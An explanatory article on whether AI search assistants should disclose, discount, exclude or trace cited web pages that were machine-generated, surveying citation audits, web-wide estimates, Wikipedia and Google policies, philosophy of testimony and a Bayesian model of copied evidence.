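# Should AI assistants discount or disclose sources that were themselves machine-generated?

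## What machine-generated sources are and how often assistants cite them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity answer many questions by searching the web, reading some of the results, and writing a reply with links to them. AI models have also written a large part of the web since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so an assistant's evidence now includes text from other AI models, and sometimes from the same model that is answering. A machine-generated source is a cited page written entirely or mostly by an AI model.

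People disagree about whether an assistant should tell the user that a page is machine-generated, give the page less weight, or treat it like any other. How much this matters depends partly on how often assistants cite such pages, and published estimates range from under 4% of cited pages to over 40%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the studies counted.

### From question to citation

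In a log of real assistant use, one user asked "can i use zofran and bisacodyl together" (Zofran is an anti-nausea drug and bisacodyl is a laxative). The language model inside an assistant could answer from what it learned in training, but it would then have no document to cite. So the assistant usually searches. It turns the question into one or more search queries, and a search index returns a ranked list of pages or passages. The assistant picks some of these, fetches their text and gives it to the model along with the question. This process is called retrieval. The model then writes the answer and links to the pages it used.

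In *RAG Collapse* (2026), Gregory Druck and Ethan Smith built a simplified version of this for an experiment. The model received numbered blocks, each with a title and a text, and an instruction to cite by number every block that informed its answer. Nothing in a block identified who or what wrote it. Commercial assistants may well pass more to the model, but their makers do not publish the details.

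The links a user sees are an incomplete record of this process, so any count of citations misses whatever an assistant read but did not link. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points to earlier work that separates the pages an assistant apparently visited from those it cited. The links also don't simply match the top search results. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports an audit of 55,393 Google queries in which nearly 30% of the domains in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the ordinary results, did not appear on the accompanying first page of results.

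### Whose prose, whose ideas

The ideas on a page can come from one party and the sentences from another. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) scores detection on prose and on ideas separately, a distinction that is useful well beyond detection.

Some machine-generated sources are entire websites. Commercial site builders can now produce every page of a blog from a title and a one-sentence summary of each post, according to *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026). He and Govindan traced one group of 18 such sites to a single advertising account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites held more than 290,000 posts.

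In AI-assisted text, unlike fully generated text, a person supplied the ideas or a first draft and a model edited or rewrote it. For example, a pharmacist who knows how two drugs interact might have a model turn rough notes into clean paragraphs. In their count, He and Govindan tried to exclude AI-assisted text. They had models polish the human-written text of 328 sites and checked that their classifier flagged almost none of them as generated. Other studies count all AI-assisted pages as generated, or count some and exclude the rest.

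The reverse also happens, when a person writes the prose but a model selects the content. Druck and Smith imagine a writer covering the best film of all time who asks ChatGPT for a list and then writes the article by hand. A detector is a program, or a general model with a suitable prompt, that classifies text as written by AI or by a person. It would label this article human-written, but it would probably flag the pharmacist's page, even though that page is the one that contains a person's knowledge.

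Druck and Smith also single out what they call self-authored references. Someone asks a model a question, has it expand its answer into an article, and publishes the article. The same model later retrieves that page when another user asks. A page that GPT-5.2 wrote from its own answer is self-authored when GPT-5.2 retrieves it, but only machine-generated when Claude does. The distinction matters because, in Druck and Smith's simulations, models cited their own pages several times as often as anyone else's. How many self-authored pages real assistants cite is unknown. Druck and Smith had thousands of real ChatGPT references but could not tell which ones ChatGPT had written.

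All the counts below are counts of prose. They take in some polished human work, and they miss borrowed ideas altogether.

### Four things an assistant could do

An assistant has to detect machine-generated pages before it can treat them differently, and the pages seldom disclose how they were made. Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University audited the citations of four assistants in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). They checked 200 of the pages their detector had flagged as machine-generated and found no statement that AI was involved. Detection therefore has to rely on the text or on what is known about the site, and it produces both false positives and false negatives.

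Detecting a machine-generated source affects the user only if the assistant then discloses, discounts, or excludes it. Disclosing means telling the user that a cited source was, or probably was, machine-generated, for instance in a note beside the link. Discounting means giving the source less weight when ranking pages, choosing which to cite, or deciding which of two conflicting pages to follow. Excluding means dropping the page before it reaches the model. Exclusion can be seen as a 100% discount, but unlike milder discounts, it leaves the assistant with no page at all if the only one about Zofran and bisacodyl is machine-generated.

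An assistant can do one of these things without another, though people often argue about them as if they were one proposal. It can disclose that a source is machine-generated and let the reader decide how much weight to give it, or it can silently discount the source, so that the user sees somewhat different links without learning why. Detection errors also have different effects in each case. An assistant can apply a smaller discount when detection is uncertain, but exclusion is all or nothing, and users can't tell when a page has been left out by mistake. A wrong label is at least visible to the reader and to the human author whose work it misdescribes.

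Ordinary search engines give some idea of how machine-written sites rank by default. In 2025, He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to queries to Bing and compared sites made up mostly of machine text with all the others they could classify. The median rank was 12 for the machine-written sites and 11 for the rest, so if Bing discounted them, it did so very lightly.

### How much of the web

The best-known estimate is that machines now write about half of new online articles. It comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies get found in search engines and assistants. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in 2026, used three commercial detectors to classify 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share classified as primarily AI-generated reached about 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 49.6% in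 the first quarter of 2025. It has stayed close to half since then and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

That figure covers only new articles, but the web also holds many old pages and pages that are not articles. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly published websites of all kinds from the Internet Archive and estimated that roughly 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* put the share at 10% in July 2026 for the whole English-language web, including old pages. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although Pew notes that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date.

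Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and 32.8% of pages in English only. This is more than three times Pew's figure, although both studies used the same archive and the same open detector, one of two that Visokay and colleagues used. Two differences in method should raise their estimate: they left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and they corrected for machine text that detectors miss, while Pew reported the flagged share uncorrected. It is hard to say whether these differences explain the whole gap. Their correction also removes false alarms, which lowers the estimate, so theirs is probably the more careful figure, but neither is precise enough to quote to the decimal.

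Visokay and colleagues also found that the machine-generated share of the total stock has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. This is consistent with Graphite's plateau, because if half of all new articles are machine-generated every quarter, the machine-generated share of the total keeps rising for years.

AI text is unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many important sites link to them. In the best-connected tier, which includes the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the least-connected tier, which includes many small-business and personal sites, 27.5% did. The share was near 6% on government and university domains and 29.5% on .com domains. An assistant that mainly cites well-known institutions will therefore encounter less AI text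 than the web average suggests, and one that cites many obscure sites will encounter more.

### How much of what assistants cite

Assistants cite a wide range of websites. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the web pages that ordinary users see. They collected 2,848 answers, of which 252 had no citations. The rest cited about nine sources each and together led to 26,266 distinct pages. Of the domains cited, 59% appeared only once.

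The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of the pages; many of the others were PDFs, videos or dead links. A commercial detector called Pangram rated 3,056 of the readable pages (16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The researchers regard this as a lower bound, since Pangram had missed about three in ten articles from sites that journalists had reported as AI-written. The 25 sites with the most citations contributed 2.9% of the flagged pages. The sites that contributed most included iere.org, where all 62 cited pages were flagged, and biologyinsights.com, where all 41 were. Pangram also flagged pages from well-known sites, including 61 of 520 from Reddit and 44 of 1,078 from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers.

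Copilot has the highest share of flagged pages, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. These figures are not directly comparable to the 16%, which is a share of readable pages only. ChatGPT's 7.3% is 765 flagged pages out of all 10,453 it cited, readable or not. The same calculation gives 26.9% for Copilot, 15.1% for Gemini and 8.4% for Perplexity, close to the published shares but not equal to them. The ranking is the same either way. If unreadable pages were spread evenly over the assistants, the flagged share of readable pages would be about 10% for ChatGPT and about 37% for Copilot.

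Allaham and Diakopoulos's figures show that answers about health had the highest proportion of machine-generated sources, at 16.3%, followed by the environment at 13.3% and politics at 11%. They write that the environment had the highest proportion, but it had the most flagged pages only because it had the most pages. These percentages are also out of all cited pages. The flagged pages add up to 3,633 across topics, compared with 3,056 distinct ones, apparently because a page that two assistants cited counts twice.

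The figures for each assistant on each topic are the easiest to misread. For example, the 7.6% given for Copilot's health answers is 655 flagged pages divided by the health pages cited by all four assistants. Copilot itself cited 2,072 health pages, so nearly a third of them were flagged.

Druck and Smith, of Graphite, found far more machine-generated text among the sources ChatGPT cites. They collected the references it gave for about a thousand questions and classed 38.9% of them as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. An earlier Graphite study, *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* (2025), found a much lower share, 18%, among the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, and 14% among articles in Google's results.

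Two more studies counted AI-generated pages among the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. Originality.ai's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated* covers 29,000 queries about health, finance, law and politics. The detector could not classify another 15.2% of the citations, so the AI-generated share of those it could classify is about 12%. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, examined the top three links in a much larger set of AI Overviews. It classified 3.6% of the pages as purely AI, 8.6% as purely human and 87.8% as a mixture (Ong, 2025, *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*).

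| Study | Assistant | Questions | Detector | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | Politics, health, environment | Pangram | Likely or highly likely AI | 16% of readable pages |
| Druck and Smith | ChatGPT | Mostly "best of" comparisons | GPTZero | AI or mixed | 38.9%, later 42.7% |
| Graphite | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Ten subject categories | Surfer | More than half AI | 18% of articles |
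| Originality.ai | Google AI Overviews | Health, finance, law, politics | Its own | AI | 10.4% of citations |
| Ong | Google AI Overviews | General search terms | Ahrefs' own | Purely AI | 3.6% of pages |

Ahrefs comes last because of how it treats mixed text. Ong splits the mixed pages into bands by how much of the text the detector attributed to AI. Including pages that are more than 70% AI raises the share from 3.6% to 11.5%. Lowering the cut-off to 40% raises it to 36.2%, and counting any trace of AI raises it to 91.4%. The same pages and detector can therefore produce figures from 3.6% to 91.4%, depending on the cut-off. Other detectors classify far less text as mixed. GPTZero rated 6.4% of the new articles in Graphite's sample as mixed. Allaham and Diakopoulos left out 283 pages that Pangram rated only "possibly AI", and including them would raise their figure from 16% to 17.4%.

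So mixed text cannot explain why Druck and Smith found more than twice as much machine-generated material as Allaham and Diakopoulos. The choice of detector may not explain it either. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tried Pangram and GPTZero on 105 articles from suspect news sites, the detectors disagreed about 19 articles but flagged almost the same number overall, 72 and 73.

The type of question looks like the better explanation. Most of Druck and Smith's questions ask for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and marketers write pages to target such questions. In January, 41.1% of the references for these questions were machine-generated, compared with 20.6% for general advice questions ("How can I improve my personal branding?"), according to the same detector. Even 20.6% is about twice the share the Northwestern audit implies for ChatGPT, so question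 type doesn't explain the whole difference. The rest may be because Druck and Smith's advice questions are also somewhat commercial. Between January and June, the share rose from 41.1% to 45.8% for comparison questions and from 20.6% to 27.5% for advice questions.

Of the five counts in the table, only the Northwestern audit comes from outside the detection and marketing industries, and it also relies on a commercial detector. Originality.ai sells detection. Ahrefs sells a detector along with its marketing tools, and Ong's article ends with an invitation to try it. Graphite advises companies on how to appear in search results and assistants' answers. The two firms that sell detectors report the lowest headline figures of the five, which is some evidence against inflated numbers. The greater risk is in the choice of questions, since a marketing firm will tend to study the ones its clients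 care about.

There is also some evidence that Google's AI Overviews cite machine-generated text more often than its search ranking would predict. Originality.ai found that 12.8% of cited pages from outside the top hundred search results were AI-generated, compared with 7.7% of cited pages from within the top hundred. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of queries and found that AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones of equal rank.

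### From pages to answers

The share of pages that are machine-generated understates how often users encounter them, because one answer cites many pages. Suppose 16% of pages are machine-generated and an answer cites nine, drawn independently. The chance that none of the nine is machine-generated is 0.84^9, or about 21%, so the chance of at least one is about 79%. An answer would cite about 1.4 machine-generated pages on average.

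The number of pages an assistant cites matters nearly as much as the share that are machine-generated. ChatGPT had the lowest share in the Northwestern audit, at 7.3%, but it cited almost 15 pages per answer. If citations are independent, an answer with 15 of them has a 68% chance of including at least one machine-generated page. For Copilot, with about eight citations per answer and a share of 26.9%, the chance is 92%.

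The assumption of independence is weak because the pages cited in one answer all respond to the same question, and some questions attract machine-generated pages while others do not. This clustering lowers the chance that an answer cites at least one such page. In the extreme case, where 16% of answers rest entirely on machine-generated pages and the others on none, the chance falls from 79% to 16%.

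Bing results from He and Govindan give a rough check on how strong the clustering is. They identified 2,470 sites made up mostly of machine text, with about six links each. That is about 15,000 links, out of the 200,000 results they would have had at twenty per query. If each result were drawn independently at that rate, 79% of queries would have at least one such link in the top twenty (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). They found one for 63.5%. If citations cluster about as much as search results do, most answers that cite nine pages would still include a machine-generated one.

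## The main positions and where they disagree

If most answers with nine citations include a machine-generated page, an assistant needs some policy on such pages, even if the policy is to do nothing. People have defended four policies. The assistant could ignore who or what wrote a page and judge only its content and publisher. It could discount or exclude machine-generated pages. It could tell the user which pages are machine-generated and let the user decide how much weight to give them. Or it could trace each claim to its original source and count that source once, whether a person or a machine wrote the pages that repeat it.

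Few people have argued for any of these positions with AI assistants in mind. The best arguments come from others who face a similar problem, though not all of their reasons apply to AI assistants. Google ranks web pages, Wikipedia's volunteers decide what to cite, librarians advise scholars, and philosophers choose which emails to read.

### Ignore the origin

In guidance for website owners published ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google (2023) argued for ignoring whether content was machine-generated. It wrote that its ranking systems focus on "the quality of content, rather than how content is produced". About ten years earlier, people mass-producing articles by hand had raised a similar worry. Google responded by improving its ranking, and nobody proposed banning human writing. Software had also long produced sports scores, weather forecasts and transcripts that people found useful.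 Google does forbid using automation mainly to manipulate search rankings.

The same policy covers Google's AI answers. According to a later Google guide for site owners, AI Overviews and its other generative features rely on its ordinary ranking and quality systems. But Google also tells owners in that guide not to recycle what others have said or what a model could easily produce, and it prefers a homebuyer's account of waiving an inspection to "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers". On another help page, Google warns that generating many pages "without adding value for users" may count as spam. The mass-produced sites that He and Govindan found would probably break that rule, but a machine-written page that reported new measurements would not.

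There is also a logical argument for ignoring origin. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* defines the fallacy as endorsing or condemning an idea for its past rather than its present merits. Theologia et Vita's *The Rise of Argumentum ad Machinam* (2025), a post on a personal blog, applies this to AI on the grounds that an argument has the same logical form whether a theologian, a student or a language model produced it. The newsletter TALK2CLAUDE also uses "argumentum ad machinam" for dismissing a text on the mere suspicion that AI wrote it, a habit now abbreviated as "AI;DR". Its author agrees that AI makes mistakes and that readers should check AI output, but objects to people rejecting the text without checking it.

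This charge has more force for arguments than for reports of fact. A reader can check an argument line by line, so it hardly matters who made it. But someone who wants to know whether Zofran and bisacodyl are safe together can't tell from a close reading of a page. They have to rely on whoever wrote it, so anything they know about the writer is relevant. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, accepts that the origin of a claim can be informative and locates the fallacy in drawing a conclusion from the origin alone.

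Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy and thinks journals should reject AI-written papers. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes his reasons. He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and often can't judge the details, so they need clues about what to read and how far to trust it. Knowing that an expert wrote the text is one such clue, which he calls evidence about evidence, and he thinks it would be one even if a model had produced exactly the same words.

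An assistant can safely ignore whether a model wrote a page only if, given the text and the publisher, that fact would not change how likely the page's claims are to be true. Knowing the publisher may sometimes be enough. Dale E. Miller, commenting on Daily Nous, argued that publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's worth that human authorship no longer matters much. A commenter called Grumpy Logician replied that papers vary dramatically even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than any reviewer. Miller agreed about authors whom readers already respect, but wasn't sure that an unknown human deserves much more attention than an AI.

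Few web pages have backing comparable to that of *Ethics*. Allaham and Diakopoulos found flagged pages on 1,754 sites, two-thirds of which had only one such page. They describe a trade-off in assistant design between drawing on a wide range of sources and being able to assess the obscure ones. Google can use other signs of a site's reputation, such as links from other sites, but a small health blog has few of those either. Ignoring whether a source was machine-generated is easiest to defend for well-known publishers, but most of the machine-generated pages that assistants cite come from other sites.

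### Discount or exclude

English Wikipedia does the opposite with its own articles. Its volunteer editors accepted a new rule against AI-written articles on March 20, 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the previous rule had only prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now also forbids using a model to add to existing articles or rewrite them. Editors may still ask a model to refine their own prose, and may use one to translate under separate rules.

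Wikipedia's norms for what editors may cite are closer to an AI assistant's problem than its norms for what editors may write. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the site's norms but is not a policy, works created by language models "are not reliable sources". An exception applies to text from a reliable outlet with rigorous oversight, if an editor can verify that the outlet checked the text for accuracy.

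Part of the reason is that models make errors. When someone gave Gemini a sentence about the greater-toothed pademelon, an invented species, its output confirmed that the animals live in Queensland's reserves and added that they are shy and nocturnal. Models are also right often enough that a user who spot-checks a few statements is likely to accept the rest. According to the information page, a text that is 90% fine and 10% false is still a huge problem in an encyclopedia.

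The other part is labour, because a model can write an article much faster than a volunteer can check it. In early March a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others, and Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new rule, told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Wikipedia responded by shifting the burden of proof. Editors who know that a model wrote a passage can act without finding a specific error, and anyone who wants to restore it must show that it meets the site's standards.

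An assistant reads much faster than a volunteer, so the volume of text is less of a problem. But it still needs a second source to check a claim about two drugs, and if a model wrote that one too, the comparison may be worth little. Shifting the burden of proof also requires near-certainty about who wrote the text. Wikipedia's editors sometimes have this because a contributor admits to using AI. Their guideline warns that some people write like language models and that style alone does not justify sanctions. An assistant looking at a stranger's website rarely gets an admission, so it has to rely much more on style.

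Some Wikipedians object to machine-generated text for a reason that has little to do with evidence. "It's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans," an editor known as Barkeep49 told Adair. An assistant's users may want that too, but many just want a correct answer.

In *Chatbots*, a two-part essay from 2024, the librarians Leticia Antunes Nogueira and Jan Ove Rein of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology argue for exclusion on other grounds. They say scholars should not cite a chatbot as a source of information at all. When a scholar quotes Darwin's remark that the earth's crust is a vast museum, readers can find the page and know whose claim it is. They can't trace or reproduce a chatbot's reply that way, and a reference to "OpenAI" would imply that OpenAI is responsible for the claim. Nogueira and Rein also worry that citing chatbots pollutes the stock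 of information, because people come to mistake a model's prediction for established fact.

They do accept citations of a United Nations report, because organisations consist of people and bear responsibility, but they say chatbot developers can't bear it in the same way. OpenAI also consists of people, so a better argument for the distinction is that the United Nations vouches for what is in its report, whereas OpenAI does not vouch for each of ChatGPT's replies.

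Nogueira and Rein also read the AI policies of seventeen publishers and academic organisations. Under these policies a chatbot can't be an author, but it is often unclear whether scholars may cite one. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and Elsevier tell authors not to cite AI as an author. The American Psychological Association does offer a format for citing ChatGPT, but adapted it from its software format on the grounds that with generated text "there is no person communicating".

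A machine-generated web page is easier to cite than a chat, because it has an address and other people can open it. Nogueira and Rein set aside search tools such as Perplexity because they assumed users would cite the original sources. That assumption made sense in 2024, but a user who follows the link now may find text written by another model.

Their objection went beyond whether a source can be looked up, though. A reader of the essay pointed out that scholars have long cited personal communications, which nobody else can check, sometimes after the person has died. The reply was that a personal communication is at least with a human. On this view, when a claim comes from a chatbot, there is no person who can answer for it.

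### Whose word is it?

Philosophers disagree about why it is ever reasonable to believe something on a speaker's word, which they call relying on testimony. On a view usually traced to David Hume, testimony is evidence like any other, and you should trust a kind of speaker as far as experience shows that such speakers get things right. Others, notably Richard Moran, think that a speaker also gives you an assurance. For example, a pharmacist who tells you that two drugs are safe together takes responsibility for that claim, and you can hold her accountable if it is false.

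On Hume's view, a model could earn trust through a good record. On Moran's, a good record would make the model a useful indicator, like a barometer, but you still couldn't take its word for anything.

TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) applies the point about responsibility to AI text. People can't verify most of what they hear, so they have to defer to one another, which exposes them to lies and mistakes. Deferring still works because speakers stake their reputations. Listeners remember who was right about what, ask follow-up questions, compare witnesses, and trust a speaker less after a mistake. With AI text there is nobody to question and no reputation at stake. TsviBT describes a model's sentence as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", and concludes that even if models have minds, the text is not the testimony of the person who posts it.

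If this were a reason to give machine text no weight at all, it would also be a reason to ignore thermometers, which can't vouch for their readings either. Doctors rely on thermometers because people have tested them against known temperatures and know how large the errors tend to be. Text generated from a database can also be checked. In 2002 a program called rambot turned US census data into short Wikipedia articles, and it started the vast majority of the site's articles on American towns. Nobody asserted those sentences one by one, but anyone could compare an article with the census.

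A typical machine-generated page has no known error rate and no table to compare it with. Models do worse on obscure and complicated subjects, according to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, but they sound just as confident. Unlike a thermometer, a model can also report on something that doesn't exist. Gemini, for example, described the habits of a nonexistent animal. The lack of a speaker therefore matters, because the reader needs some other reason to believe the page, such as measured accuracy or agreement with a source that someone stands behind.

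Sometimes the text itself provides that reason. In July 2026 Matthew Braham, another commenter on Daily Nous, asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would not be worth reading if an AI had found it. If a proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, readers don't have to trust whoever produced it, but health pages have no such check.

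A publisher can also adopt a model's text as its own. Suppose a hospital has a pharmacist check an AI-written page on drug interactions before publishing it, and corrects any mistakes people find later. Readers can then rely on the hospital, and Wikipedia's exception for outlets with rigorous oversight applies. Schwitzgebel would probably still prefer a page that the pharmacist wrote. He thinks people approving a finished text easily accept an approximate word, when they would have looked for the right one if they were writing it themselves. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens as a person changes more of the model's text.

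A name on the site doesn't guarantee any of this checking. Grokipedia has a famous owner, Elon Musk, but an AI model writes it. Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* reports that ChatGPT cited it for stronger claims about the Iranian government's links to the company MTN-Irancell than Wikipedia makes. ChatGPT also cited it for details about the historian Richard Evans that the Guardian had debunked. Pangram, the detector in the Northwestern audit, flagged pages from the Times of India and the Economic Times, and Allaham and Diakopoulos could not say how much oversight such publishers exercise. Bylines can also be invented, as the one on the egg site was.

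The argument from accountability is therefore a reason to discount pages that nobody takes responsibility for, whether a person or a machine wrote them. It applies to an anonymous page that a freelancer wrote in ten minutes to fill a website, but not to the AI-written page that the hospital checked. An assistant that followed this argument would look for someone responsible for the page, and would treat machine authorship as a warning that there may be nobody.

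### Tell the user

Disclosure appeals to people who think that origin matters but don't want the assistant to decide how much. Allaham and Diakopoulos lean this way. They accept that AI-generated text is not necessarily low quality, and they cite research on users' demand for labels that would let them avoid such text. But they also raise the possibility of omitting AI-generated sources, particularly if their quality turns out to be lower. The flagged pages they checked did not mention AI, so a user who followed the links would not have learned that the text might have been machine-generated.

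The case for disclosure is that users have different needs, and the assistant often doesn't know what is at stake. Someone choosing a restaurant may not care who wrote the list, while someone about to take two drugs together may want to open only pages signed by a doctor or hospital. Some people would use an AI label just to save time. Patrick Lin wrote on Daily Nous that skipping AI text is a reasonable way to limit one's reading, since AI lets people produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them.

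OpenAI treats its links as disclosure. In reply to the report about Grokipedia, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT "clearly shows which sources informed a response". That helps readers who know what Grokipedia is, but not those who take it for an ordinary encyclopedia.

The main objection to disclosure is that a label gives users too little information to judge the page. Users can't tell from the words "probably AI-generated" whether anyone checked the page or where its claims came from. The assistant has read the page along with several others, and most users won't, so it is strange to leave the decision to them. They may ignore the label or reject accurate information because of it. Defenders of disclosure can reply that the assistant could add what else it knows, for instance that a page has no named author and cites no sources.

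If an assistant relies on publishers to say which pages are machine-generated, disclosing this to users can also give publishers a reason to keep quiet. Google advises websites to explain their use of automation where readers might wonder how a page was made. Factually.co does this on its homepage, where it calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that accuracy is hard. It had 28 flagged pages in the Northwestern audit. An assistant that relied on such statements would label factually.co but miss the egg site. If the label drove visitors away, factually.co's owners would have a reason to remove the statement. Academic authors may already be withholding disclosure for a similar reason. A commenter on Daily Nous cites a study by He and Bu (2025) in which 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed AI assistance, and suggests that authors fear discrimination if they disclose it.

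Nogueira and Rein want AI-generated text labelled, even though they call detection tools "deeply unreliable". They think norms can work without enforcement. Nobody can police the rule against citing papers one hasn't read, but scholars who break it risk embarrassment when they get the paper wrong. That is plausible for scholars, who have reputations to protect, but it's hard to see why the risk of embarrassment would sway the owner of an egg site with an invented author. In practice, then, the assistant would have to detect AI-generated text itself.

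### Trace the claim

TsviBT's essay also contains an argument for tracing claims to their source. In its example, David is deciding whether Alice should be ostracised. Carol says that Alice is a liar and Bob says that she is a cheat, but both are relying on Eve, so they are not two independent witnesses. David should want to know this, and to get back to what TsviBT calls the "root testimony".

An assistant could do the same with web pages. Suppose it finds eight pages saying that two drugs are safe together. It traces the claim on each page back through links, named studies and similar wording until it reaches someone who ran a trial, kept records or made a ruling. If six of the pages lead back to the same drug label, they count as one source, and the assistant should cite the label.

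It makes no difference who or what wrote those six pages, because a person who copies the label adds as little as a model that does. The assistant therefore doesn't need an AI detector, and nobody can accuse it of prejudice against machines. Google similarly recommends first-hand reviews over summaries that restate what is available elsewhere, though it doesn't claim to count origins.

The other two pages are harder to assess because they cite nothing. Machine text often lacks sources. TsviBT describes it as "unsourced quasi-consensus glosses", and Nogueira and Rein report a similar worry, that the output of language models is mostly untraceable. If a pharmacist wrote one of the two pages from her own practice, it is an original source and should count. If a model wrote it, the claim came from the model's training data or from pages it retrieved, possibly from the same drug label, and the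 page may be a seventh copy. The two cases can look identical. So an assistant that traces claims still needs to know who wrote a page, but only when the page's claims can't be traced.

The assistant could avoid it altogether by giving no weight to any claim it can't trace. But then it would lose the pharmacist's page, along with a lot of practical knowledge that people put online without citing sources. A milder rule would be to give every untraceable page a little weight, whoever wrote it, and to tell the user that it names no source. This would undervalue the pharmacist's page and probably overvalue the model's. How bad that is depends on how many pages of each kind there are.

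### Where they part

These policies are easier to combine than the debate suggests. An assistant that traced claims to their sources and disclosed AI writing could write: "Six of these pages repeat the drug's label. Another gives no source and was probably written by AI." Google already ranks pages without regard to whether AI wrote them, while advising publishers to disclose AI use. Nogueira and Rein refuse to cite chatbots and also demand labels. But an assistant can't both ignore a page's origin and discount the page for it. It also can't label a page it has excluded, though it could tell the user how many it left out.

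Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, including whether machine-generated pages provide independent evidence. If such a page mostly repeats what is on other pages, or what the assistant's own model learned in training, then finding the claim there again adds little, and an assistant that counts pages will be too confident. This would favour tracing, and some discount where tracing fails. If such pages often draw on evidence that the assistant would otherwise have missed, excluding them loses that evidence.

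The dispute between Google and Wikipedia depends mostly on accuracy. If pages by models are right as often as pages by people on obscure sites of the same kind, an assistant that adopted Wikipedia's presumption against machine text would lose useful pages and gain little. If the models' pages are wrong more often, even after the assistant has taken the publisher into account, it has a reason to discount them, and the larger the difference, the more it should discount them.

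Discounting, excluding and disclosing machine-generated sources all depend on being able to recognise them. Eli Alshanetsky made this point about journals in a comment on Daily Nous, arguing that without a public method of verification, a rule that authors must be human can be enforced only through honour pledges and "subjective sniff tests". Someone could accept Schwitzgebel's argument and still want an assistant to ignore a source's origin because they don't trust the detectors.

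The last question is how people respond to disclosure and discounting. Readers may use a label to decide which claims to check, or they may stop believing anything labeled. Publishers who lose traffic for using AI could hire someone to check their pages, or they could buy a tool that disguises the text, which may well be cheaper.

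## Whether a machine-generated page counts as separate evidence

Suppose an assistant finds a page saying that Zofran and bisacodyl are safe together, and then a second page that agrees. How much the second page should raise the assistant's confidence depends on how often such pages are right and on whether its author copied the first page, in which case it would agree even if the claim were false. For simple cases, probability theory gives an exact answer, which is the same whether people or models wrote the pages.

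### How agreeing pages add up

Let h be the probability that a page makes a claim if the claim is true, and f the probability that it makes the claim if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, reading the page multiplies the odds that the claim is true by h/f, the page's likelihood ratio. If h is 0.8, f is 0.2 and the odds start even, one page raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Two pages are independent evidence for a claim if, whether the claim is true or false, finding it on one page does not make it more likely to appear on the other. Suppose the claim starts at even odds and each page is four times as likely to include it if it is true as if it is false. When pages are independent, these ratios multiply, so two pages raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, and five raise them to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.

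Now suppose the author of the second page copies the claim from the first with probability c, and otherwise works independently. The second page then repeats the claim with probability c + (1 − c)h if it is true and c + (1 − c)f if it is false. Its agreement multiplies the odds by

(c + (1 − c)h) / (c + (1 − c)f)

With c at 0.9, this is 0.98/0.92, or about 1.065, and the two pages give 81%. If three more authors copy from the first page at the same rate, the five pages give about 84%. It would take 22 pages written this way to move the odds as far as one more independent page. With c at 0.5, five pages would give 95%, so occasional copying weakens the evidence much less than habitual copying.

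Agreement between pages adds nothing if the pages carry no information individually. When h equals f, every ratio is 1, so a thousand agreeing pages leave the odds unchanged. Philosophers have proved more general versions of this result. Poston (2021) notes in *Coherence & Confirmation* that people usually take them to show that each report must support a claim by itself before agreement between reports can add anything.

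A second page that disagrees with the first counts as much as a fully independent page would. Suppose every page says either that the combination is safe or that it is unsafe. A faithful copy can't contradict its original, so if the first page says "safe" and the second says "unsafe", the second wasn't copied from the first. The probability that the second page says "unsafe" is (1 − c)(1 − h) if the combination is safe and (1 − c)(1 − f) if it isn't. The (1 − c) cancels in the ratio, which leaves (1 − h)/(1 − f), or one quarter, and takes the odds from 4 to 1 back to even.

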